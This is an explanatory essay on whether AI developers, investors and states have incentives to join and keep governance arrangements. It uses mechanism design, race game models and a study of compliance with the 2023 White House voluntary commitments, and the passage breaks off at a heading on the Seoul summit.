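# Incentive compatibility in AI governance: whether developers, investors and states have reasons to accept and keep an arrangement

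## What makes a governance arrangement incentive compatible?

Rules are incentive compatible when the people and organisations under them serve their own interests best by following them. The idea comes from economics, where it guides the design of auctions, taxes and contracts, and writers on AI governance apply it to a harder setting. A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Investors fund them, a few governments have legal power over them, and other governments compete with those few. No authority has power over all of these parties. Any arrangement for governing advanced AI, whether a treaty, a licensing law or a company charter, needs the cooperation of parties who can refuse to join and may be able to break it later.

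The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) sets three requirements for a governance structure in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. It has to work satisfactorily if it governs, keep its integrity while the technology and the world change fast, and be "incentive-compatible enough" that the relevant actors adopt it and continue to support it. A plan can meet some of these requirements but not others. The paper proposes that companies open to shareholders worldwide build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government rules. Bostrom grants that a project run by the United Nations could be more inclusive than a company, but objects that it may not suit the people who now hold power and money, and so may never exist.

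### The idea in economics

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion of incentive compatibility to the field in 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that, in his formulation, a mechanism is a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. The mechanism is incentive compatible if truthfully reporting private information is every participant's best choice whatever the others do (a dominant strategy).

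Rules that look reasonable often fail to be incentive compatible. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives the example of a sale in which the object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each value is equally likely, and only its holder knows it. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever a trade would benefit both, sets the price halfway between. A seller who honestly reports $0 sells at $10 or $50, for an average gain of $30. If the same seller claims $80, the sale goes through only half the time, but at $90, so lying raises the average gain to $45. Even the best plan under which neither side gains by lying or trades at a loss misses a mutually beneficial trade one time in twelve.

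Myerson's definition also covers conduct. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for participants to report honestly what they know and act as instructed, meaning that each does best by complying as long as the others do. Both honesty and obedience matter for AI because a developer knows more about its models than any inspector and may also be able to train a model that no inspector sees.

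Willingness to take part is a separate constraint, as another of Myerson's examples shows. A project needs 100 of public money and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, while one who abuses the post succeeds a quarter of the time and pockets hidden benefits worth 30. A manager with no money at stake must receive at least 120 for success to have a reason to be diligent, because diligence raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points and 25% of 120 is 30. The public then expects to lose 40. If it instead paid nothing and threatened the manager with a punishment worth 120 for failure, it would expect to gain 20. But no one would freely accept such a post, and Myerson calls this "a terrible solution", equivalent to conscription under threat of bodily harm. Securing good conduct takes less money when people cannot refuse to take part. A government can sometimes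 impose such terms on a company, but nobody can impose them on a nuclear-armed state.

Voluntary agreement is harder to reach when many parties must all consent. The Academy's survey cites a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that if a shared project needs unanimous consent, the probability that it gets funding falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that all could gain. In the survey's historical example, French villages required unanimity for drainage and enclosure while English villages did not, which may partly explain why English farm productivity grew faster between 1600 and 1800. Treaties resemble the French system because they bind only the states that consent. The problem is smaller for frontier AI because few states can build it.

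Hurwicz (2007) argues in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* that enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in the game that people actually play. He rejects some economists' description of an equilibrium as self-enforcing because no player gains by departing from it alone. That argument compares only the moves that the rules allow, while real players also consider illegal ones, and a normally law-abiding player may stop obeying if everyone else cheats. Someone also has to watch the enforcers. Hurwicz's answers include voters who can dismiss corrupt officials and a ring of three guards in which each watches the next. States under a treaty are closer to the ring, because they have no common electorate.

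### Three tests and four kinds of actor

In AI governance, the meaning of incentive compatibility has widened from truth-telling under given rules to whether powerful actors will accept an arrangement and stick to it. An arrangement meets the *participation condition* for an actor if the actor expects to do at least as well inside as outside, after accounting for the burdens of membership. It meets the *compliance condition* if an actor that has joined expects to do at least as well by keeping the terms as by breaking them, openly or in secret. It has *durability* if both conditions continue to hold as capabilities, power and stakes change. These three criteria cover Bostrom's demands for adoption, continuing support and robustness, but not his demand that the structure should govern well.

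An actor deciding whether to participate compares the arrangement with its *outside option*, which is what it can expect if it refuses to join or if the arrangement collapses. Those can be very different situations. A state that stays out of a pact that goes ahead anyway may benefit from the others' restraint without limiting itself, but if its refusal makes the pact collapse, it faces a race. Designers can make joining more attractive or refusing less attractive, and some proposals do both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches an agreement under which states without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips, which would both reward states that join and penalize those that don't.

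Four kinds of actor can determine whether most arrangements succeed, because each has something to withhold. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, control the models, the research staff and much of the knowledge about what the models can do. They can refuse to share test results or to slow down. Investors can withhold capital. Bostrom noted in 2025 that frontier companies' capital needs were climbing into the hundreds of billions of dollars, a scale at which the number of private investors with enough money starts to shrink.

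The host state, meaning the government of the country where a developer is based, can block training runs and sales, and can grant or refuse subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers. Investors most want restraint from it, above all a promise not to expropriate, meaning not to take the company's assets or their value by seizure, special taxes or forced terms. Rival states can run competing projects, close their markets, or seize data centres on their own soil if the host breaks its word. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that they could steal a leading project's models and, at the extreme, launch a limited military strike on its data centres or chip factories.

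These actors want conflicting things. A rival state may feel safer if the host government can halt a dangerous training run at a day's notice, but an investor sees that power as a first step towards losing the investment.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether a party benefits from restraint often depends on what the other side does. Two simple games describe the possibilities, and people frequently confuse them even though they call for different remedies.

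*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates the first game with two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that builds while its opponent does not can take 2 from the opponent. If both build, they reach a standoff and each loses 1. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B refrains | B builds |
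|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Both states would rather both refrain (top left) than both build (bottom right), but they end up both building. If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Building is better by 1 in either case, so A would build even if it fully trusted B to refrain. The remedy is to change the payoffs. A reliable penalty of more than 1 for building makes refraining the better choice whatever the other side does, and so does a reward of the same size for refraining.

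The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and apply it to a race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The payoffs below are theirs, again with A's first. (Their printed table fits their own definition only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the unequal cells are swapped here.)

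| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If B holds back, restraint is worth 10 to A and racing is worth 2. If B races, restraint is worth 0 and racing is worth 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. Neither side has to be punished for racing, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, A does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will too is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would be one in two. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, in general, the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less perfect verification has to be.

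Katzke and Futerman also distinguish two tools that discussions of treaties often conflate. A commitment device changes a player's payoffs, for instance by staking its reputation on a public promise. Verification leaves payoffs unchanged but gives players confidence about what the others are doing. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a stake as large as survival. If they are right, a true prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence is close to hopeless. Monitoring is still useful in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if a player caught cheating suffers for it.

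The same technology can produce a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman's essay on the AI race treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and firing them as a stag hunt, because a state that strikes first suffers retaliation and so prefers peace, but would still rather strike than wait for an attack it believes is coming. They think the dangers of an AI race (war, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of power at home) make it a stag hunt, though this holds only for governments that believe in those dangers. According to the essay, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the players think catastrophe is unlikely, and becomes a stag hunt once the perceived risk passes some crossover point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the type of game depends on the perceived cost of losing control, the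 winner's advantage and the gap between the two states. Two governments with different beliefs may therefore be playing different games with each other, in which case assurance that the other side will hold back will satisfy only the one that sees a stag hunt.

### A worked example

Suppose a state is considering a pacing agreement, which would slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The numbers here are invented and the units don't matter. Keeping the terms is worth 10 to the state, and staying out is worth 6. Cheating is worth 16 if undetected and 2 if detected.

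The state does better by joining, since 10 is more than 6. Whether it then complies depends on the chance of detection, *p*. Cheating has an expected value of 16(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 16 − 14*p*, which is no more than 10 when *p* is at least 3/7, or about 43%. Below that, the state still does better by joining, but it joins in order to cheat. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that anyone will change their behaviour.

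If the technology advances until undetected cheating is worth 30, and nothing else changes, the expected value of cheating becomes 30 − 28*p* and the required chance of detection rises to 20/28, or about 71%. An inspection system that catches half of all cheats was good enough at signing, when cheating had an expected value of 9 against 10 for compliance. Under the same system, cheating now has an expected value of 16. To keep cheating from being worth more than compliance without better detection, the parties would have to raise the value of compliance from 10 to 16, or penalize detected cheating enough to lower its value from 2 to −10.

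Heavier penalties discourage cheating, but they can also discourage honest states from taking part, because inspectors make mistakes. Suppose the prize is the original 16 and the parties cut the value of detected cheating to −20. If inspectors never accuse honest members, a one-in-six chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But if they wrongly condemn an honest member 15% of the time, honest membership is worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20, or 5.5. Staying out is worth 6, so an honest state stays out. Reducing false accusations improves both compliance and participation.

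Participation can also fail on its own. If the state pulls ahead of its rivals and staying out becomes worth 11, it will want to leave even if it could never get away with cheating.

The calculation treats a state as a single actor that weighs expected values, but real governments and companies contain factions that want different things. It also assumes that cheating is detected early enough for a response to matter. Decision-makers act on the figures they believe, so a monitoring system that would catch 80% of cheats won't deter anyone who believes it would catch only 20%.

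### What the tests leave out

The people who use mechanism design choose its goals. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* (2007) mentions social welfare, trading profit, a fair allocation of resources and a sound environment as possible objectives, and the same methods apply to all of them. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) warns that the choice of an institution is likely to reflect its designer's interests.

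An arrangement can meet every condition for incentive compatibility and still be dangerous. For example, the leading developers, their investors and two governments might agree to divide the market between them, keep the results of hazardous-capability tests secret and train new models as fast as the supply of chips allows. Each might prefer this to open competition and see no gain in breaking the agreement, so it could last for years. Yet the risk of a catastrophe would be no lower than before. The participants' interest in their own survival might not stop them, because the conditions concern what actors expect, and an actor that underestimates a risk will willingly join an unsafe arrangement.

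An incentive-compatible arrangement can also be unfair. In one of the incentive-compatible plans for Myerson's sale, the object changes hands only at $90, so a seller who values it at nothing gains $90 while the buyer gains $10. The participation condition can also be met through threats instead of benefits. In the earlier example, anyone able to reduce the state's outside option from 6 to 1 could get it to sign by offering membership worth only 2.

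Incentive compatibility doesn't take into account people whose refusal wouldn't threaten an arrangement. Bostrom concedes that under a model based on shareholding, populations in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, but replies that they would plausibly have even less under the realistic alternatives. This is a reasonable argument for choosing one feasible structure over another, but those populations still have no say in which structures are feasible, because that depends on the actors whose refusal would threaten an arrangement.

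## When does it pay competing developers to hold back?

A frontier developer that slows down may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. But it also has a selfish reason to slow down, because a catastrophe involving any one company's model could put all of them out of business. Several researchers have modelled how self-interested developers weigh these pressures. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether rivals respond to restraint and how badly a disaster would hurt the developers themselves.

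Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each firm has a capability, meaning how quickly it could develop society-changing AI without safety precautions, and decides how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if others don't reciprocate, gain little by exploiting others' restraint, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. They didn't work out how much of each would be enough, which the newer models are meant to do.

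### A race with a shared disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at a rate that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means keeping capability at the threshold as both rise at speed *g*.

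A firm's profit rises exponentially at rate α with its own capability and falls exponentially at rate β with its rival's. Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. One more unit of capability then multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, while one more unit for its rival cuts that profit by 63%. If both gain a unit, both profits grow 2.7-fold. A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time.

The danger may grow during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting from the safety threshold worth as much to the firms as the race they actually face. A constant rate of 0.5, for example, means a 39% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

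One of the two cutoffs that determine what the firms do is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is how much faster their profits grow if both race than if both pace. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing together is worth more to them than pacing together. Either firm can secure at least the value of racing together by choosing to race, because a slower rival would only raise its profit. Below the cutoff, therefore, a pacing agreement fails the participation condition.

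The higher cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which is how much faster a firm's profit grows if it races while its rival keeps pacing. It is larger because the rival makes no extra progress that would hurt the racing firm. Above this cutoff, the hazard outweighs the gain from racing, so a firm does better to keep pacing even if its rival would never respond.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level and not too far above safety wait for safety to catch up and then pace. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, and a firm that is ahead chooses the best moment to let its rival do so. Below the lower cutoff, only racing is an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both are. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing isn't, because a leader would gain by staying safely at the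 threshold for a while as its rival closed the gap. Even the pacing strategy doesn't guarantee safety, because the leader races forever if safety starts far enough behind.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table applies the same profit formula to a simpler case where two tied firms at the safety threshold each choose once whether to race or pace forever. The hazard is constant and the discount rate is 3. Each figure is the present value of a firm's profits relative to its initial rate of profit.

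| | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pace** | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| **Both race** | 0.435 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| **Firm races, rival paces** | 0.556 | 0.417 | 0.370 |
| **Firm paces, rival races** | 0.303 | 0.256 | 0.238 |

At a hazard rate of 0.3, the firms do not want to cooperate, even though a race would bring a 78% chance of disaster within five units of time. They discount the future steeply and count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about society's losses.

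At 0.9 this one-off choice is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.2 it is a stag hunt.

Pacing is possible in the middle regime only because real firms choose repeatedly. Each can watch the other and start racing when the other does, so a firm that breaks away can't keep getting the 0.417. If its rival responds at once, it gets 0.345, which is less than the 0.400 it got from pacing. A threat to race forever after any breach can therefore sustain a pacing agreement without fines or a regulator. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

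But neither firm can reach this better outcome alone. If the firms are level, one that slows by itself doesn't reduce the risk, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. A leader has a little more influence, but whether it gains by slowing depends on what its rival does next, which the leader can't control. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 while its rival has 0.10. Racing immediately gives the leader a payoff of 0.345. If the leader instead paces until the rival catches up, its payoff is 0.340 if the rival then races on and 0.370 if the rival then paces.

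Firms give up less by holding back when safety advances faster. With *g* = 0.9, a pacing firm gives up only a tenth of its top speed, so the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, too low to sustain pacing when *g* is 0.5, now exceeds both. Patience also favors restraint if the hazard keeps rising, since patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. They also treat *g* as given, so the firms in their model can't speed up safety by spending more on it.

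### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. In reality, companies develop and use AI systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival can't see the capability until it is deployed, which is also when the capability starts to affect profits and risk.

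A firm that cheats on a pacing agreement can now race for a period *L* before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never close because both firms have the same top speed. In the middle regime, the compliance condition therefore holds only if *L* is no longer than *L*\*, the lag at which cheating and complying are worth the same.

For the example with *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives an *L*\* of about 0.61 units of time, compared with about 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. The firms would want an agreement at either hazard, but in the less dangerous race cheating must be discovered about seven times faster for pacing to hold. If the hazard is above the higher cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm wouldn't gain from cheating even if it were never discovered. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff,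 no lag is short enough. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The practical suggestion from Fudenberg and Koh is that firms should commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. (States face a similar problem with each other, but have different means of monitoring.)

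*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies competing firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain.

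In this model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and at high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help. At intermediate trust, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which removes the equilibrium where both stop at once. That equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough. Stopping first is a particular disadvantage here because a firm can't start again, whereas in the September model it can.

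Some evidence suggests that people respond to rivals as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and that those who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development. Participants in an idealised game don't have a company's investors or information, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

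### More than two developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies (labs) passing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing the period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

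Labs race in this model mainly because each bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and can improve its odds of winning the prize at the others' expense. Gan measures the combined effect of these incentives by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. A reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, but a racing lab requires about 8.3 points, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

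| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed** | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast, but not whether they do race. Gan also acknowledges that the share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first have to count all the hazard they create, the contest accounts for only 39%.

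In the same calibration, labs hold back much less when they have more competitors. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50%. Four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't increase the hazard if the share of computing power spent on capability research stays the same. If every lab brings its own hazard, each may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

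Because each lab contributes separately to the risk, a lab that holds back alone does some good, unlike a firm that is level with its rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It still achieves far less than a common rule would, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go at the coordinated speed wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. That conclusion depends on labs choosing their research shares only once, so they can't threaten to retaliate, and it is this threat that sustains pacing between Fudenberg and Koh's two firms.

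Gan's most unusual result is that labs would slow to the coordinated pace out of self-interest if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase a hazard they all share. Gan offers this as an idealized case, because real publication is delayed, leaves some research private and also informs foreign rivals.

### Models in which danger doesn't deter

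In some models, a bigger potential disaster doesn't give developers more reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms rush to deploy a system even though they expect to lose from doing so. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the payoffs. The firm that deploys first pays a fixed cost. If the system is safe, that firm takes most of its value and the second firm gets the rest. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

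Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the second firm gets 10% of the system's value, and a disaster would cost each firm 100. If the system is worth 30, the first firm can expect to lose 8.4 and the second 17.6. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each would rather be first than second. Firms race once the system is worth more than 15.6, although going first doesn't break even until it is worth 41.7. Doubling the cost of a disaster to 200 raises the break-even value to 69.4, but firms still start racing at 15.6 because a firm suffers the loss whether it comes first or second.

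This reasoning holds only if a firm expects its rival to deploy even if it waits. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, the alternative to going first would be that neither firm deploys, and the size of the disaster would matter again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can influence each other this way because each sees what the other does and can respond.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similarly bleak conclusion with a shorter argument. They describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability gains, so each side cuts it to the minimum. They present this mainly as a contest between countries but also apply it to AI labs.

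The payoff contains no loss from a disaster, so no level of risk could make restraint worthwhile. Even a developer with no competitors would cut safety if it valued only capability. By this payoff alone, the two sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that a rival's gain hurts a developer more than an equal gain of its own helps. Otherwise both would rather race, and there is no dilemma. The model may describe leaders who think only about dominance, but it can't show how developers that fear a catastrophe would behave.

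### Rewards for safety

Developers might also hold back because safer products can be more profitable. According to Askell and colleagues, this normally requires that buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, and that the maker of an unsafe product faces lost sales, a damaged reputation, lawsuits or regulation. They doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI, partly because customers can't easily judge a complex system. Companies also tend to neglect harm to people who aren't their customers, and a catastrophe would mostly harm such people.

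*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) shows that competition can increase spending on safety. In its model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The businesses pay for accidents like bad legal advice, so a safer chatbot lowers their costs and wins them market share. They generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit its safety work brings the businesses.

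In this model, the supplier's customers compete with each other. Tsoy's main analysis has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risk. The result is a reason to expect progress on faults that customers notice and pay for, but it doesn't give developers a reason to slow down.

Catalini and colleagues would strengthen the incentive with strict liability and compulsory insurance. In their analysis, companies that bear none of the cost of failures spend the minimum on checking what their AI systems do, and spend more as their liability rises. This is a plausible remedy for harms that a company survives, but a much weaker one for a disaster of the kind in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that no longer exists can't pay damages.

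The best-known argument that competition can favour safety is the "Race to the Top", which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt published safety techniques. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is real, but considers these effects strong enough to counteract it.

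The mechanism is believable, since skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. The essay's evidence is one executive's account of his own company's recruiting, with no figures on how many practices spread or what they cost. A practice can also spread without anyone slowing down. A company could match a rival's testing programme to attract staff and still train its next model as fast as possible.

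Gan's calculations suggest that if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power, the most the rule would allow, because safety work leaves less danger for further delay to remove. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress encourages restraint, because in their model it lets a firm develop faster without any risk.

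Rewarding slowness itself would have a stronger effect. Suppose staff and customers reacted so badly to a firm outrunning safety that α, the rate at which its own progress raises its profit, fell from 2 to 1.6. With β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs would drop from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.3 and 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 would then exceed both cutoffs, so a firm would no longer gain by racing while its rival paced.

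Amodei also acknowledges that although leading gives a company more influence over others, it accelerates the whole field. In the same essay he asks for legislation to pace AI development, so he evidently doesn't expect the race to the top to set a safe speed without help.

### A broker that funds safety research

Kapelko proposes a way to fund safety without government compulsion. An independent broker would match labs that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or discoveries, charge a fee on each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Here, the harm is that cooperation speeds up the race. As the research made deployment safer, the suicide region would shrink and eventually disappear.

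Labs would use the broker if the fee were lower than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one directly. Two labs that met through the broker might later deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko would deter this by excluding them from future deals, which is a serious penalty if deals are frequent and profitable.

Charging labs for the harm they might cause conflicts with attracting them to a deal, because the fee grows with the size of the potential disaster while the gain from a deal grows with the value of the labs. Suppose a lab does five years of safety research before deployment, the research accumulates at a rate of 0.1 a year, and labs' values grow by 20% a year. Under Kapelko's formula, the full fee then exceeds the gain from a deal once the loss from a disaster is more than about 1.6 times the two labs' combined value. Kapelko expects the gains to comfortably exceed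 any reasonable fee, which is plausible for moderate harms. If the potential loss were much larger than the labs' combined value, the broker would have to charge less than the full fee or lose its customers.

The scheme also fails if too much of the research it pays for makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that beyond a critical level of this leakage, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. In a stricter version of the model, a very large volume of deals is counterproductive at any level of leakage. The broker would also have to start work well before the labs were ready to race to deployment.

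### When developers disagree about the risk

None of these models allows for developers with different estimates of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the same hazard, and their results change a great deal without that assumption. If one firm in the earlier example with *g* = 0.5 estimates the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 1.2, the first expects at least 0.435 from racing but only 0.400 from mutual pacing, so it won't join any agreement to pace.

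The second firm believes that a race carries a 70% chance of disaster in every unit of time. But if the two firms are level, it can't reduce that risk by slowing down, because its rival will keep advancing. Racing is worth 0.313 to it and pacing alone is worth 0.238, so it races too.

A smaller disagreement can undermine compliance instead. If the firms' estimates are 0.6 and 0.9, both gain from an agreement. But the less worried firm will cheat if it can hide its progress for more than about 0.09 units of time, while the other would comply even if it could hide its progress for up to 0.61. In both examples the lower estimate determines whether pacing is possible. The rival that never stops in *Racing to Ruin* has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh treat that rival as irrational, but a rational firm that thinks the risk is low would behave in much the same way.

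Developers' public statements give some idea of their estimates of the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. If they meant it, and if their companies weigh costs as the model's firms do, both men put the hazard above the lower cutoff. But such statements are easy to make, and they give no information about competitors who think the danger is smaller.

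Sharing safety test results could bring the developers' estimates of the hazard closer together, but that would help only if the less worried developer became more worried. If both concluded from the results that the hazard was 0.3, neither would have a commercial reason to hold back.

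## Do developers keep voluntary commitments, and why do some ask for binding rules?

Leading AI developers have made written safety promises to governments and the public since 2023. No law required the early ones, and a company that broke them risked little more than bad publicity. How well companies kept these early promises gives some evidence of how developers behave when only reputation and self-interest hold them to an arrangement.

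### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

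*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Two researchers scored every company independently and at first agreed on only 76% of the scores, largely because the commitments were vague.

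A missing point doesn't prove a broken promise, because the companies had mostly promised to act, not to publish evidence that they had acted. This matters most for the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a stolen model. Companies averaged 17% on that commitment and eleven of them scored zero, but a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in public. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks.)

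High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies had nothing to watermark because they made no models of that kind. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

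The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. If so, those companies joined partly because they had to change little, and their high scores don't show that a promise can restrain a company with a strong reason to break it. The study can't confirm this because it has no data on what the companies would have done without the commitments.

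### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

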